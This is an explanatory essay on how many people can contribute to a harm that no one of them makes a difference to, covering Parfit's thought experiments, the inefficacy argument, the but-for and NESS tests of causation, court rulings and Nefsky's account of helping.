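# Contributing to a harm without making a difference to it

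## How can many people cause a harm that none of them makes a difference to?

Many serious harms result from the acts of a great many people, none of whom seems to have made a difference. Car exhaust warms the climate, but the climate would be just as warm with one fewer driver. A bad candidate who wins an election by thousands of votes would have won without any one of them. Moral philosophers, and judges who have to decide who caused what, need a way to determine whether a person in that position helped cause the outcome and, if she did, whether that counts against her. The same puzzle arises for any enterprise with many contributors, including the research that makes artificial intelligence more powerful and perhaps more dangerous.

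An act *makes a difference* to an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. An act is a *contribution* to an outcome if it is part of what caused the outcome, whether or not it made a difference. A *collective impact case* is one in which enough acts of one kind cause or prevent a serious harm, though no single act seems to make a difference. The dispute is over whether anyone contributes in such a case, or whether an act that makes no difference therefore contributes nothing.

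### The but-for test

It is natural to think that causing something means making a difference to it, and the law starts from the same idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) is the *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without the act.

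Suppose somebody wrongfully destroys the life preserver on a tugboat, and later a crewman falls overboard and drowns. To apply the test, we imagine the same voyage with the life preserver still on board. If a shipmate would have thrown it and the crewman would have caught it, then destroying it was a cause of his death. If he would have gone under before anyone reached the rail, then destroying it was not a cause, even though it was wrongful. The idea is clear enough, but the relevant facts are hard to prove because they concern a voyage that never happened.

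The test can handle joint action when every contribution is needed. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a rescue in which four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four join in. Each of them makes a difference of a hundred lives, because if any one stays away, the hundred die. These differences add up to more than the number of people saved, but Parfit accepts this because each person saves the hundred with the help of the others. The number of causes becomes a problem only when there are more than enough of them. An *overdetermined harm* is a harm for which more causes were present than were needed, so that it would have occurred without some of them.

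### Three ways for the test to fail

Two arsonists each set a fire, and the fires join and burn down a house. Either fire would have been enough on its own, so removing just one would not have saved the house. By the but-for test, neither fire caused the loss. In Parfit's version, X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and each shot is lethal.

Judges do not accept the test's result for such duplicate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts universally hold two culpable people liable when each did enough to produce the harm, and almost always hold a culpable person liable even if the duplicate was a natural event. One way to repair the test is to describe the harm more exactly. Without this fire, the house probably would not have burned at just that moment and in just that way, so this fire counts as a cause. But if the description is detailed enough to deal with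 every counterexample, nearly everything turns out to be a cause of everything else.

In *pre-emption*, one cause forestalls another that would have had the same effect. Suppose one arsonist's fire burns a house down shortly before a second arsonist's fire reaches it. Courts hold the first arsonist liable and not the second. This is surely right, but neither would be liable under the but-for test. Including the time in the description of the harm helps somewhat this time, because the house would have stood a little longer without the first fire.

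It does not help in a case that Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, takes from Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is offered a job in chemical weapons research, which he thinks nobody should do. If he turns it down, another scientist will take it and do equivalent research, so nothing happens sooner or goes worse because George accepts. His work may have a large impact on the world, and it makes no difference only because the other scientist's work would have had a similar impact.

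The third kind of failure involves many small acts, each neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. In a small example, there are three causes, any two of which would be enough to produce the harm, and courts impose liability there too. The UK Supreme Court considered a much larger example in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021). Some businesses were insured against interruption by a notifiable disease occurring within a certain distance of their premises, such as 25 miles. The government then imposed national restrictions in response to COVID-19 cases all over the country. The insurers argued that the businesses would have lost the same money without the local cases, so the local cases had not caused the loss.

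The court disagreed, holding that every case of illness before the restrictions was a separate and equally effective cause of the government's action, even if no case was necessary or sufficient by itself. The judges were interpreting contracts, and they relied partly on what the parties to such a policy could reasonably have intended, so the ruling doesn't establish anything about blame. But a senior court did treat each case as one cause among very many, knowing that it failed the but-for test.

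### Harmless Torturers and Drops of Water

Two imaginary cases from Parfit have shaped most of the philosophical discussion. In the first, which he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer then turns a switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim can't perceive the effect of any single turn, but after the thousandth he is in severe pain.

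The torturers then reorganise and become the Harmless Torturers. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. The day's total is still a million turns, and the victims suffer the same severe pain. But no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

Parfit's Drops of Water has the same structure, with a benefit in place of a harm. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. The cart will go out to the men, who will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit supposes that a hundred altruists have already poured, so every man will get at least a tenth of a pint, and he assumes that no man could notice a thousandth more. The other nine hundred should obviously pour too, because if they all do, each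 man drinks a full pint.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky (2015) retells both cases in a form many readers will have met first. In the desert case, there are ten thousand men and ten thousand pints of water. In the torture case, the torturers share a single victim, who is wired to a dial with a thousand settings, and each torturer turns the dial up by one setting.

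Either of the two fires could have burned the house alone. In these cases, one pint or one turn of the switch is nowhere near enough on its own, and nobody else is ready to supply it if the agent holds back. The act seems to make no difference because it is so small.

Parfit believed that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. On that view, each Harmless Torturer does make a difference, because he slightly increases the suffering of each of a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal. But Parfit preferred not to rest the case on this view because of another example, in which a Single Torturer acts alone. Through natural causes, the victims are already in about as much pain as five hundred turns would have produced. The torturer presses his button, which has exactly the effect that one torturer in the crowd would have had. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong, but he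 knew many people who disagreed. If they are right, the wrong that each torturer does in the crowded case must have to do with what the torturers do together, not with his own small effect.

### The inefficacy argument

Each torturer now has a defence, and each altruist who would rather drink her own pint has an excuse. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The outcome will be the same whether or not I do this act.
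2. An act that makes no difference to an outcome does nothing to bring that outcome about.
3. An outcome gives me a reason to refrain from an act only if the act does something to bring it about.
4. So the outcome gives me no reason to refrain.
5. The same holds for everyone else, so the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain.

(For a benefit, "a reason to do the act" replaces "a reason to refrain".) The first three steps are the premises, and the rest follows from them if everyone is in the same position. The conclusion is very hard to believe, because it implies that when a thousand people torture a thousand others, the victims' agony gives none of the torturers any reason to stop. So we have to reject at least one premise.

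Some philosophers deny premise 1, arguing that each act has a chance of carrying the total over a threshold. Venkatesh points out that this argument does not apply to George, who is certain to be replaced.

A larger and more varied group rejects premise 3. They accept that the single act may do nothing to bring the outcome about, and look for a different reason against it. Parfit argued that even if an act harms no one, it may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. That seems right for X and Y and their two lethal shots. To settle which acts belong to the set, Parfit picked out the smallest group of people of whom it is true that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have occurred. This excludes Fred Astaire, Parfit's example of someone who had nothing to do with the shooting. It works less well when five people stand on a platform and the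 weight of four is enough to save a hundred miners. Any two of the five then make up a smallest group, and there is no reason to choose one pair over another. Nefsky reports that Parfit later conceded that his refinements excluded the acts he had wanted to include.

Parfit also saw that a latecomer raises a problem. Suppose the cart holds a thousand pints and is already full when you arrive with one more. Adding yours would only make a pint overflow, so it seems clear that you have no reason to pour. But once you have poured, you are in the same position as every other altruist, because the men would have drunk just as much if any one of you had stayed at home. To distinguish you from the others, Parfit had to appeal to what each person knew or had reason to believe at the time.

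Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), requires more for membership. People act together when each of them intends to do his part in a common project, and each is then an author of what they all do. Kutz grants that this leaves out drivers, who have no common project of damaging the climate. Nefsky doubts that it covers even the torturers. One of them might turn the dial for fifty dollars, having agreed only after satisfying himself that his turn would make no difference to the victim. It is not obvious that he intends to do his part in torturing anyone.

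Garrett Cullity appeals to fairness, arguing that if a group ought to relieve the men's thirst, it is unfair for some members to leave the work to the others. He accepts that the unfairness arises only once others have begun, so while nobody has poured, or while all the torturers are still pressing their buttons, no particular person is acting unfairly. Jonathan Glover raised a different objection, that people who don't contribute need not add to anyone else's burden. If six people can push a car up a hill and eight are present, two who sit down leave the rest to push harder, but "no-one has to vote harder because I do not vote".

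Nefsky thinks Glover's point misses what Cullity had in mind, and she offers a better one. She imagines that one of the people pushing the car, a man she calls Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. His pushing doesn't speed the car up or make the work easier for the others, so it doesn't seem to be a fair share of the job, or any share at all. Small may owe the others some useful task, if there is one he can do, but he hardly owes them a useless push.

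The same difficulty applies to the idea that pouring in a pint *expresses* solidarity with the other altruists. It may well do so, but so would wearing a T-shirt in support of the project, and a reason that applies equally to both is not a reason to put water in the cart. Nefsky argues that switching to a moral theory on which more than outcomes matters doesn't avoid the difficulty either. A follower of Kant may say that keeping the pint means refusing to help people in need, but that is a fair description only if the pint would have helped them.

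Nefsky argues that all these replies leave the act *superfluous*, and that they cannot work until somebody shows it is not. A case she discusses suggests that this may be possible. Suppose everyone at the hill is like Small, and thousands of them together can push the car up. It then no longer seems silly to say that each does his share by pushing, even though no single push makes a difference.

That leaves premise 2, the step from making no difference to doing nothing. An act may have a part in producing an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. The NESS test, from legal theory, treats an act as a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. Both fires pass this test. Nefsky proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Such accounts don't depend on a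 favourable threshold or on reasons unrelated to causation. But they still have to explain what my pint did for the men if they would feel exactly the same without it.

### Contribution and blame

Even if one of these accounts is correct and each torturer does contribute to the pain, it doesn't follow that the contribution matters morally.

Two of Parfit's cases show that knowing an act caused a death does not tell us whether the act was wrong. In the first, X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In the second, X does the same, but Y can save someone else's life only by acting in a way that, as a side effect, kills Parfit at once and without pain. Y knows about the poison and goes ahead. Y's act kills Parfit in both cases, but Parfit judges that Y acts wrongly in the first and does what he ought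 to do in the second.

Kutz holds that a person can be linked to a harm, and owe a response to it, without having done anything wrong. Suppose two friends go for a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins it. Kutz thinks the friend at the car owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or help with the cost. A person can also be blameworthy without contributing to the harm. The second arsonist, whose fire reached the house after it had burned down, contributed nothing to the loss but may be just as blameworthy as the first.

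## When is an act a necessary part of a sufficient set of causes?

A house burns down only when enough conditions come together, such as a spark, oxygen, something to burn and nobody nearby to put it out. To apply the NESS test, we look for a group of conditions that was enough for the harm only because it included the act. The group doesn't have to include every condition that was present.

### From Mill to Wright

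The idea that causes come in sets is much older than the test. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace it to Arthur Schopenhauer and John Stuart Mill. Mill argued in 1843 that the cause of an event, strictly speaking, is the whole set of conditions that together guarantee it under the laws of nature, with no unnecessary conditions included. He thought that calling the spark the cause and the oxygen a mere condition reflects our purposes and has no basis in science. He also saw that an effect such as death can come about in several ways, each with its own set of conditions. But he assumed that only one of these sets would be complete on any given occasion, and the two fires are a counterexample.

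H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré dropped that assumption in *Causation in the Law* (1959), a study of how lawyers and ordinary people decide what caused a particular injury. They held that a condition could be a cause if it was a necessary part of one complete set of sufficient conditions, even if a second set was also complete.

The philosopher John Mackie gave the best-known formulation of this idea in 1965. An *INUS condition* is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit is insufficient by itself, because the fire also needs something flammable nearby. It is non-redundant, because the other conditions would not have started a fire without it. The combination is sufficient for a fire but unnecessary, since houses also catch fire in other ways.

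Philosophers and lawyers often credit Mackie with the idea behind the NESS test, but Wright and Puppe credit Hart and Honoré. Mackie used INUS conditions to describe general causal laws, such as the law that short circuits cause fires. When he asked what caused one particular fire, he still counted something as a cause only if the fire would not have happened without it, so his view does not help with the case of the two arsonists.

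Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, named the NESS test in 1985. He defined a cause as "a necessary element of a set of antecedent actual conditions that was sufficient" for the outcome. West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, describes Hart and Honoré's test as largely identical. Wright mainly added broader claims about what the test could do. He claimed that it captured the essence of causation, included the but-for test as a special case, and would resolve the cases that had troubled tort scholars for generations. In *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011), he replied to critics and defended the view that omissions can be causes. In *Causation (Contribution) and the 'No Worse Off' Limitation on Liability* (2022), he expanded the acronym differently, as "necessary for the sufficiency of a sufficient set". The new wording is clumsier but more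 accurate, because the act must be necessary for the set to be sufficient but need not be necessary for the harm.

Wright marks the difference by distinguishing strengths of necessity. A condition is *strongly* necessary if it passes the but-for test. It is *weakly* necessary if it was necessary for the sufficiency of some set of conditions that was actually present. Anything strongly necessary is also weakly necessary, because the set of all the conditions present was sufficient for the harm, since the harm occurred, and would not have been sufficient without the act. So every cause under the but-for test is also a cause under the NESS test, and the NESS test adds others only when the harm is overdetermined.

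### Applying the test

To find out whether an act caused a harm:

1. List the conditions that were actually present before the harm occurred, including the act.
2. Choose from the list a set that was sufficient for the harm under the laws of nature.
3. Take the act out of the set, put nothing in its place, and see whether the remaining conditions are still sufficient.
4. If they are not, the act is a cause. If they are, try another set. The act fails only if no sufficient set needs it.

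The second step matters most. Under the but-for test, we examine all the conditions that were present, while under the NESS test we can leave some out. For the first arsonist, we can choose a set made up of his fire, a wind blowing towards the house, enough fuel along the way, a house that will burn, and no rain or fire brigade to stop the fire. We leave out the second fire, although it was also present. The conditions in this set were enough to destroy the house, and without the first fire they would not have been, so his fire was a cause. The same reasoning, with the second fire in place of the first, shows that the second fire was a cause too.

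A set of causes is sufficient only if it would have produced the harm, not if it merely could have. A federal appeals court made this point in *June v. Union Carbide* (2009). Many substances can cause a given cancer, but a patient can't treat each one she was exposed to as a cause just because it could have produced the disease.

Wright and Puppe deny that leaving out the second fire amounts to imagining that nobody lit it. On their view, we need to ask only whether the listed conditions completed a process that the laws of nature describe, not what would have happened otherwise. They point out that the second question can be speculative. To say what would have happened if a driver had not been going ten miles an hour over the limit, we would have to guess how fast he would have been going, or whether he would have been playing golf instead. I think they overstate the contrast, since step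 3 still requires a judgement about what a smaller set of conditions would have done.

The main advantage of this test is that it doesn't require guessing what other people would have done. George is a chemist whose rival would have taken the weapons job if George had refused it. The rival did no weapons research, so no such research by him is among the actual conditions. If George's work was needed to complete a set of conditions that produced a weapon, it was a cause, however eager the rival was to do it.

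Pre-emption works in much the same way. If one fire burns a house down before a second arrives, a sufficient set that depends on the second fire must also include the house still standing when that fire arrives. The house has already burned down by then, so the set is never complete. Only the first fire passes the test, which matches what courts decide.

The test gives the wrong answer, however, if "sufficient" only means "guarantees the outcome". Suppose we leave the standing house off the list of conditions and include only the second fire, the wind, the fuel and the absence of a fire brigade. These conditions guarantee that no house will be standing on the plot by evening, because either the second fire burns it or something else already has. Without the second fire, the remaining conditions don't guarantee this, so the second arsonist would count as having destroyed a house that had already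 burned down. Wright and Puppe avoid this by requiring the conditions to complete every step of a causal process, from the flame to the timber. But whoever applies their test must then already know how fires destroy houses and which fire destroyed this one. That is acceptable for a judge, but less satisfying for a philosopher who wanted a definition of causation that didn't presuppose any causal knowledge.

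The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects the whole approach. According to Wright's *Moore on Causation and Responsibility* (2024), Moore denies that particular causes are instances of general laws and holds that we simply recognise causation when we see it. Wright objects that this relies too heavily on Moore's own intuitions. Moore's view also offers little help with collective harms, since nobody can see one car's exhaust warming the climate.

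The NESS test is harder to apply to omissions than to fires. Robertson, in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, describes an Alabama case from 1928 in which a company rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver ran into somebody without pressing the brake pedal. Working brakes alone or pressing the pedal alone would have made no difference, so on the court's reasoning neither failure was a cause. Wright's 2022 article treats an omission as something that makes a protective process fail, and focuses on the point at which the process irretrievably failed. Here the braking failed at the pedal, before the state of the brakes came into play. That seems to make the driver's omission a cause and the company's not, although one might expect both to pass the NESS test, as the two fires do. The result therefore depends on which description of the failure we accept.

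### Four contributions to one harm

Suppose the fish in a lake will die if the water contains at least 10 units of a pollutant on a certain day. By that day, four people acting independently have added some. A added 6 units, B and C added 4 each, and D added 2. The total is 16 units, so the fish die.

| Person | Units added | Total without this person | Minimal sufficient sets that include this person |
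|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | {A, B} and {A, C} |
| B | 4 | 12 | {A, B} and {B, C, D} |
| C | 4 | 12 | {A, C} and {B, C, D} |
| D | 2 | 14 | {B, C, D} |

Nobody passes the but-for test, because the total stays at 10 or more when we remove any one person. Yet all the pollution came from these four people.

A *minimal sufficient set* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any member is taken out. There are three in this example, and each adds up to exactly 10. Everyone belongs to at least one, so all four pass the NESS test. (For each set, we take for granted the background conditions, such as the presence of fish.)

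Surprisingly, D's act is a necessary part of a sufficient set, made up of the acts of B, C and D. B and C put in only 8 units between them, which was not enough without D's 2. A and B didn't need D's units, because they had already put in 10. A's 6 units were also in the lake, but that doesn't change whether B, C and D together added enough.

The table suggests a shortcut. An act passes if some combination of the other contributions is below the threshold but reaches it when the act is added. D passes because B and C together added at least 8 units but fewer than 10.

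D passes only narrowly. If B and C had each added 5 units, the others' contributions could add up to 5, 6, 10, 11 or 16, and none of these totals is in the range D needs. D would no longer be a cause, even though D had done the same thing. It is odd that someone's causal role depends on how other people's amounts happen to add up. The oddity mostly disappears when there are a great many small contributions, because some combination of them will usually fall just short.

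Timing also matters. If the fish had died as soon as the total reached 10, and A and B had added their pollutant first, C and D would have been in the position of the second arsonist, because their units would have reached a lake where the fish were already dead.

### How courts have treated such harms

Judges faced overdetermined harms long before the NESS test had a name. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), a New York case that Robertson describes, twenty-six mill owners each discharged a very small amount of waste into a creek. Together they left it stinking and useless, though no single mill seemed to make a noticeable difference. The court held the owners liable by treating them as if they had acted together. They had no actual agreement, but each knew what the others were doing and what the combined result would be.

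In *Anderson*, a Minnesota case from 1920, a landowner claimed that a railway engine had started a bog fire that later flared up and destroyed his property. The railway replied that other fires might have swept over the property first. The court asked whether the railway's fire was a "material or substantial factor" in the damage, and was prepared to hold the railway liable even if its fire had merged with one that nobody was to blame for.

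"Substantial factor" then entered the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow but don't have to. *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand 2019) explains that the drafters meant the phrase to deal with cases like the two fires and to exclude trivial causes, but courts began using it in any case with several causes. Some jurors might take "substantial" to require more than the but-for test, and others less.

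The third *Restatement* (2010) dropped the phrase. Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule. Section 27 adds that each of several acts is a factual cause of a harm if, without the others, it would have been a but-for cause of that harm at the same time. This covers the two fires but not the lake, because even A's 6 units would have killed nothing on their own.

Comment f on section 27 goes further and counts an act as a factual cause even if it needed other acts to make it sufficient. In its illustration, five units of pollution are enough to cause an injury, and seven defendants each release one. No single release was necessary or sufficient, but any five form a minimal sufficient set. Each defendant belongs to fifteen of the twenty-one such sets. Under comment f, all seven are therefore factual causes, and so are A, B, C and D. Section 36, however, excuses trivial contributions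 to overdetermined harms.

The US Supreme Court was more reluctant in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to a man who died after a binge on several drugs. A federal statute imposed a minimum of twenty years in prison if death "results from" the use of the drug. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but they couldn't say that the man would have lived without it. The court held that contributing was not enough. If the heroin would not have killed him by itself, the prosecution had to prove that he would have lived without it. The court left open what should happen if the heroin alone would have been sufficient.

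The heroin might well have been a cause under the NESS test. It would have qualified if it was lethal in combination with some of the other drugs, and those drugs would not have been lethal without it. But the court was interpreting the ordinary words of a criminal statute with a severe penalty, so its decision is weak evidence about what causation is.

*Paroline v. United States*, decided a few months later, was about compensation. Doyle Paroline had possessed two images of a child's sexual abuse, which thousands of other people had also viewed. The victim sought about $3.4 million for lost income and the cost of treatment. Nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller without him. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that he owed her restitution, in an amount that reflected his relative role in causing her losses.

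The court's majority did not use Wright's test to decide whether Paroline had caused those losses. It said that an act neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome cannot "in a strict sense" have caused it, but that the law sometimes needs a less demanding standard to serve its purposes. On Wright's test, if Paroline's act was a necessary part of a sufficient set, it was a cause in the strict sense. The law would then not need a less demanding standard, and the court was mistaken about what strict causation requires.

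The UK Supreme Court came closer to Wright's view in the *Arch* insurance case, where it treated each case of COVID-19 as a cause of the national restrictions. The judges compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary or sufficient, but the judges thought it appropriate to call each person's involvement a cause of the loss. If the pushers are equally strong and fourteen are needed, any fourteen form a minimal sufficient set, so all twenty pass the NESS test. The people pushing the bus are acting together, unlike the people who caught the disease, but the NESS test doesn't require a common purpose.

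The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, moved in the opposite direction from *Arch* in the same year, in *Doull v. Foster* (2021). Laura Doull had visited a medical practice three times with shortness of breath, which a nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, attributed to her asthma and allergies. Doull in fact had blood clots in her lungs, and she later died of a disease they can lead to. The jury found that Foster had been negligent in failing to diagnose the clots, but that this had not caused Doull's death. A defence expert had testified that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome.

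Doull's family argued that the jury should have considered whether the negligence was a substantial contributing factor. The court disagreed and held that the but-for test is the right one in most negligence cases, including those with several alleged causes. A harm can have any number of but-for causes, so the test can still be used when there are several. The court also stopped using the substantial factor test for cases like the two fires. Judges should instead tell jurors about two careless campers whose fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge, and explain that each camper is a cause because each fire alone would have destroyed it.

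That instruction doesn't help with the lake, where nobody did enough alone to cause the harm. The court mentioned the *Restatement*'s idea of causal sets in a footnote, but only as an optional aid to jurors. It still insisted that a defendant is a factual cause only if the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's act. On that reading, A, B, C and D would not be causes under either the special instruction or the ordinary rule.

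The court left the older test in place for asbestos and other toxic substances, so a real case about the lake might come out differently. But it treated those cases separately mainly because a plaintiff often can't prove which exposures were necessary. In the lake example, we know exactly how much each person added and that no single contribution was necessary.

### Whether the NESS test should replace the but-for test

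Turton (2014), in *Using NESS to overcome the confusion*, argues that the but-for test makes causal problems harder to see. British courts have long allowed a claim to succeed if a defendant's negligence made a "material contribution" to the harm. The rule goes back to a Scottish case, *Wardlaw* (1956), in which a worker fell ill after breathing silica dust, only some of which was due to his employer's breach of duty. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether this rule is an exception to the but-for test, which Turton thinks is the wrong question because the test was never an adequate account of causation. With the NESS test and a clear definition of the damage, we can ask directly whether the dust from the employer's breach was part of what caused the damage.

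West reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a legal test of causation should limit liability, give clear and consistent results, and avoid being too harsh on people who have suffered harm. The but-for test does well on the first two, but if two hunters shoot a walker at the same moment, it holds neither liable. "Material contribution" can produce fairer results, but it is so vague that a judge may rely on intuition. West argues that the NESS test meets all three requirements. That is plausible when we know the threshold and the amounts, as we do with the lake. But in *Wardlaw*, a judge applying the test would have had to estimate how much dust was enough to make the worker ill, and the test doesn't make that easier.

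Weigand, who represented the defendants in *Doull*, wants to keep the but-for test and limit the exceptions. People use the test every day without difficulty. In Robertson's example, "Did I wake you?" means "Would you have gone on sleeping if I hadn't dropped my shoe?" Weigand also thinks the test protects an important principle, that people should pay only for harm that their own conduct produced. He accepts liability for the two fires because each would have destroyed the property alone. He thinks Comment f removes this safeguard and conflicts with the wording of the section it is supposed to explain.

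Weigand is right that the cases differ. Each arsonist would have burned the house down alone, whereas D alone would have done no harm to the fish. But a rule that excuses everyone who did too little to cause the harm alone would let people escape liability for any harm, however great, if enough of them each did a small enough part of it. Under that rule, the twenty-six mill owners would not be liable for ruining the creek. Weigand suggests handling hard cases through the law on people who act together or at the same time, which is roughly what the court did in *Warren*. The mill owners hadn't agreed to anything, though, so the court had to infer a unity of action to reach a result that the NESS test gives directly.

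Wright thinks people often confuse the but-for test with what he calls the "no worse off" limitation, which may explain some of the test's appeal. If a defendant wrongfully caused a harm, but the same damage would have occurred anyway without wrongdoing by anyone, perhaps the victim should not be compensated for it. On this view, a negligent fire that merges with a lightning fire is still a cause of the loss, and whether the owner can recover damages is a further question. Courts don't always seem to apply this limitation. In *Anderson*, the court was prepared to make the railway pay even if the other fire was innocent. But the distinction between causation and compensation explains how someone can accept that D helped kill the fish and still think it matters that they would have died without D.

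Courts have not yet adopted the NESS test as their ordinary rule, despite its academic support. West observed that Wright's 2011 chapter cited no court that had expressly used it. Wright (2023), in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, claims that courts increasingly accept it, including the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Arch* gives him some support, but *Burrage* and *Doull* are hard to reconcile with general acceptance. The Massachusetts court estimated that more than two-thirds of American jurisdictions require but-for causation in most cases. Since the two tests disagree only about overdetermined harms, most of those cases would have the same result under either.

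## Can an act help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it?

A cause can be useless. Suppose you park at a meter that somebody has already paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. You know this but put in more money anyway. Later the police don't give you a ticket because they see that the meter shows a time after six. Your money helped cause this, since it is why the meter showed that time. But you wasted it, because you wouldn't have got a ticket without it.

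Julia Nefsky uses this example in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) to separate three relations between an act and an outcome. The act may be part of the cause of the outcome, it may *help* to bring the outcome about, or it may make a difference to it. To help, in Nefsky's sense, is to make a causal contribution that is *non-superfluous*, or of some use. An act that makes a difference also helps, and an act that helps is also part of the cause, but Nefsky denies that the reverse is true in either case. The money in the meter was part of the cause but didn't help, and she argues that a pint of water in the cart can help without making a difference.

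If Nefsky is right, premise 2 of the inefficacy argument is false. She has argued since her doctoral dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, that rejecting this premise is the key to solving the whole problem.

### Nefsky's condition

If a useful contribution need not make a difference, we need another way to tell it from a useless one. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* quotes a condition proposed by Nefsky. Suppose an act of X-ing could be part of what causes an outcome Y. The act is non-superfluous, and so could help bring about Y, if and only if, when the agent does it, Y may still fail to come about at least partly because too few acts of X-ing are done.

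Nefsky finds three conditions in this, all of which must hold at the time of the act:

1. Y may occur.
2. Y may not occur.
3. Y may not occur at least partly because there were too few acts of X-ing.

The last of these implies the one before it, but listing them separately is useful because acts can be useless in different ways. Pouring is useless if the cart will break down before it reaches the men, because their relief can't occur, and also if the cart is already full, because their relief can't fail to occur. At the parking meter, you may or may not get a ticket, since you might have parked over the line or too far from the curb. But you won't get one for lack of money in the meter, so adding money doesn't help.

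In Drops of Water, all three conditions hold while the altruists are still deciding. The men may get relief or go on suffering, and if they go on suffering, it will be because people poured too little water. So each pint could help, but whether it does depends on what happens next. If hardly anyone else pours, your pint doesn't help, although it could have.

The condition also applies to harms. A Harmless Torturer could help cause the victims' agony if, when he presses his button, it is still possible that the victims will escape it because too few of the others press theirs.

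One advantage of the account is that it can deal with Parfit's latecomer, who adds a pint to a full cart. Parfit had to distinguish her from the other altruists by what each knew, but Nefsky can appeal to the state of the cart, which might still have gone out half empty when the others poured but not when the latecomer did.

Nefsky argues that a possible shortage of pints makes one more pint useful, even though one more will never end the shortage, because each pint makes *progress* by bringing every man a drop closer to relief. She thinks people already have this idea. *The Problem of Collective Impact*, written before the 2016 US election, describes people who plan to vote for Hillary Clinton because they think their votes will do something towards getting her elected. Nefsky conjectures that these people are not imagining a tie that their own vote would break. But she admits that if pressed,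 they are likely to switch to another justification, such as expressing support. That might just mean that they were confused to begin with. A better argument for the condition is that it explains why the pint looks worth giving and the parking money doesn't, even though neither seems to make a difference.

### How the condition differs from the NESS test

The NESS test and Nefsky's condition can give different answers. We apply the test by looking back from an outcome that has already occurred, and the condition by asking what was still possible at the time of the act.

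Suppose each coin in the meter buys an hour. When you arrive at four o'clock, the meter already has two coins in it, and you add a third. An officer comes by at half past five, when any two of the coins are enough to save you from a ticket. Your coin and one of the earlier coins form a minimal sufficient set, so your coin passes the NESS test. It is still useless, because you were already in no danger of a ticket for lack of coins when you added it.

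The polluted lake is different. D passed the NESS test when B and C added 4 units each but, oddly, would have failed it if they had added 5 each. Nefsky's condition doesn't depend on how much they added. If D acted while B and C were still deciding, the fish might still have survived because too little pollution was added, so D's act could have helped kill them whatever B and C went on to do.

But this doesn't remove the oddity entirely. Nefsky's condition applies only to acts that could be part of the cause, and it doesn't specify what being part of the cause involves. If we use the NESS test for that, D's act *could* help in either version of the story but *did* help only in the version where B and C added 4 each. The two tests are therefore better seen as complementary, since we can use the NESS test to determine whether an act was a cause and Nefsky's condition to determine whether it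 was a useful one. Tiefensee also tries to answer the inefficacy argument in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, but starts from overdetermination and Mackie's INUS conditions.

Nefsky's condition has an advantage for someone deciding what to do. An altruist holding a pint can't yet know which sets of pints will turn out to have been sufficient, but she may well know that the cart is not full. The condition is less useful in a *closed case*, where the outcome no longer depends on what people do. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) treats such cases, including that of George the chemist, as a separate problem that may need a separate solution. Nefsky thinks there is some reason not to be the last of the Harmless Torturers, even if the full harm is by then inevitable. Since the last torturer doesn't help in her sense, that reason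 must come from something other than helping.

### How strong is a reason to help?

It would not be much of a solution if every altruist had a reason to pour, but one so weak that feeling slightly thirsty outweighed it. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, report that Nefsky is sympathetic to the view that three things make a reason to help stronger:

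- a more serious outcome
- a larger causal contribution to it
- chances of success closer to fifty-fifty, so that the outcome is more "up in the air"

Their example is an election in which the better candidate has a 50% chance of winning. The chance that your vote decides the result may be about 1 in 60 million. But when you vote for her, she could still lose for lack of votes, so your vote will have helped if she wins. Its chance of helping is therefore 50%.

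It is hard to see why the reason to vote should be strongest at 50%. If the candidate has a 95% chance of winning but could still lose for lack of votes, your vote has a 95% chance of helping, so one would expect the reason to be stronger than at 50%. The natural reply is that a candidate so far ahead hardly needs your vote. That sounds right, but it seems to mean that your vote is unlikely to make a difference, and Nefsky was supposed to explain the value of helping without relying on the chance of making a difference.

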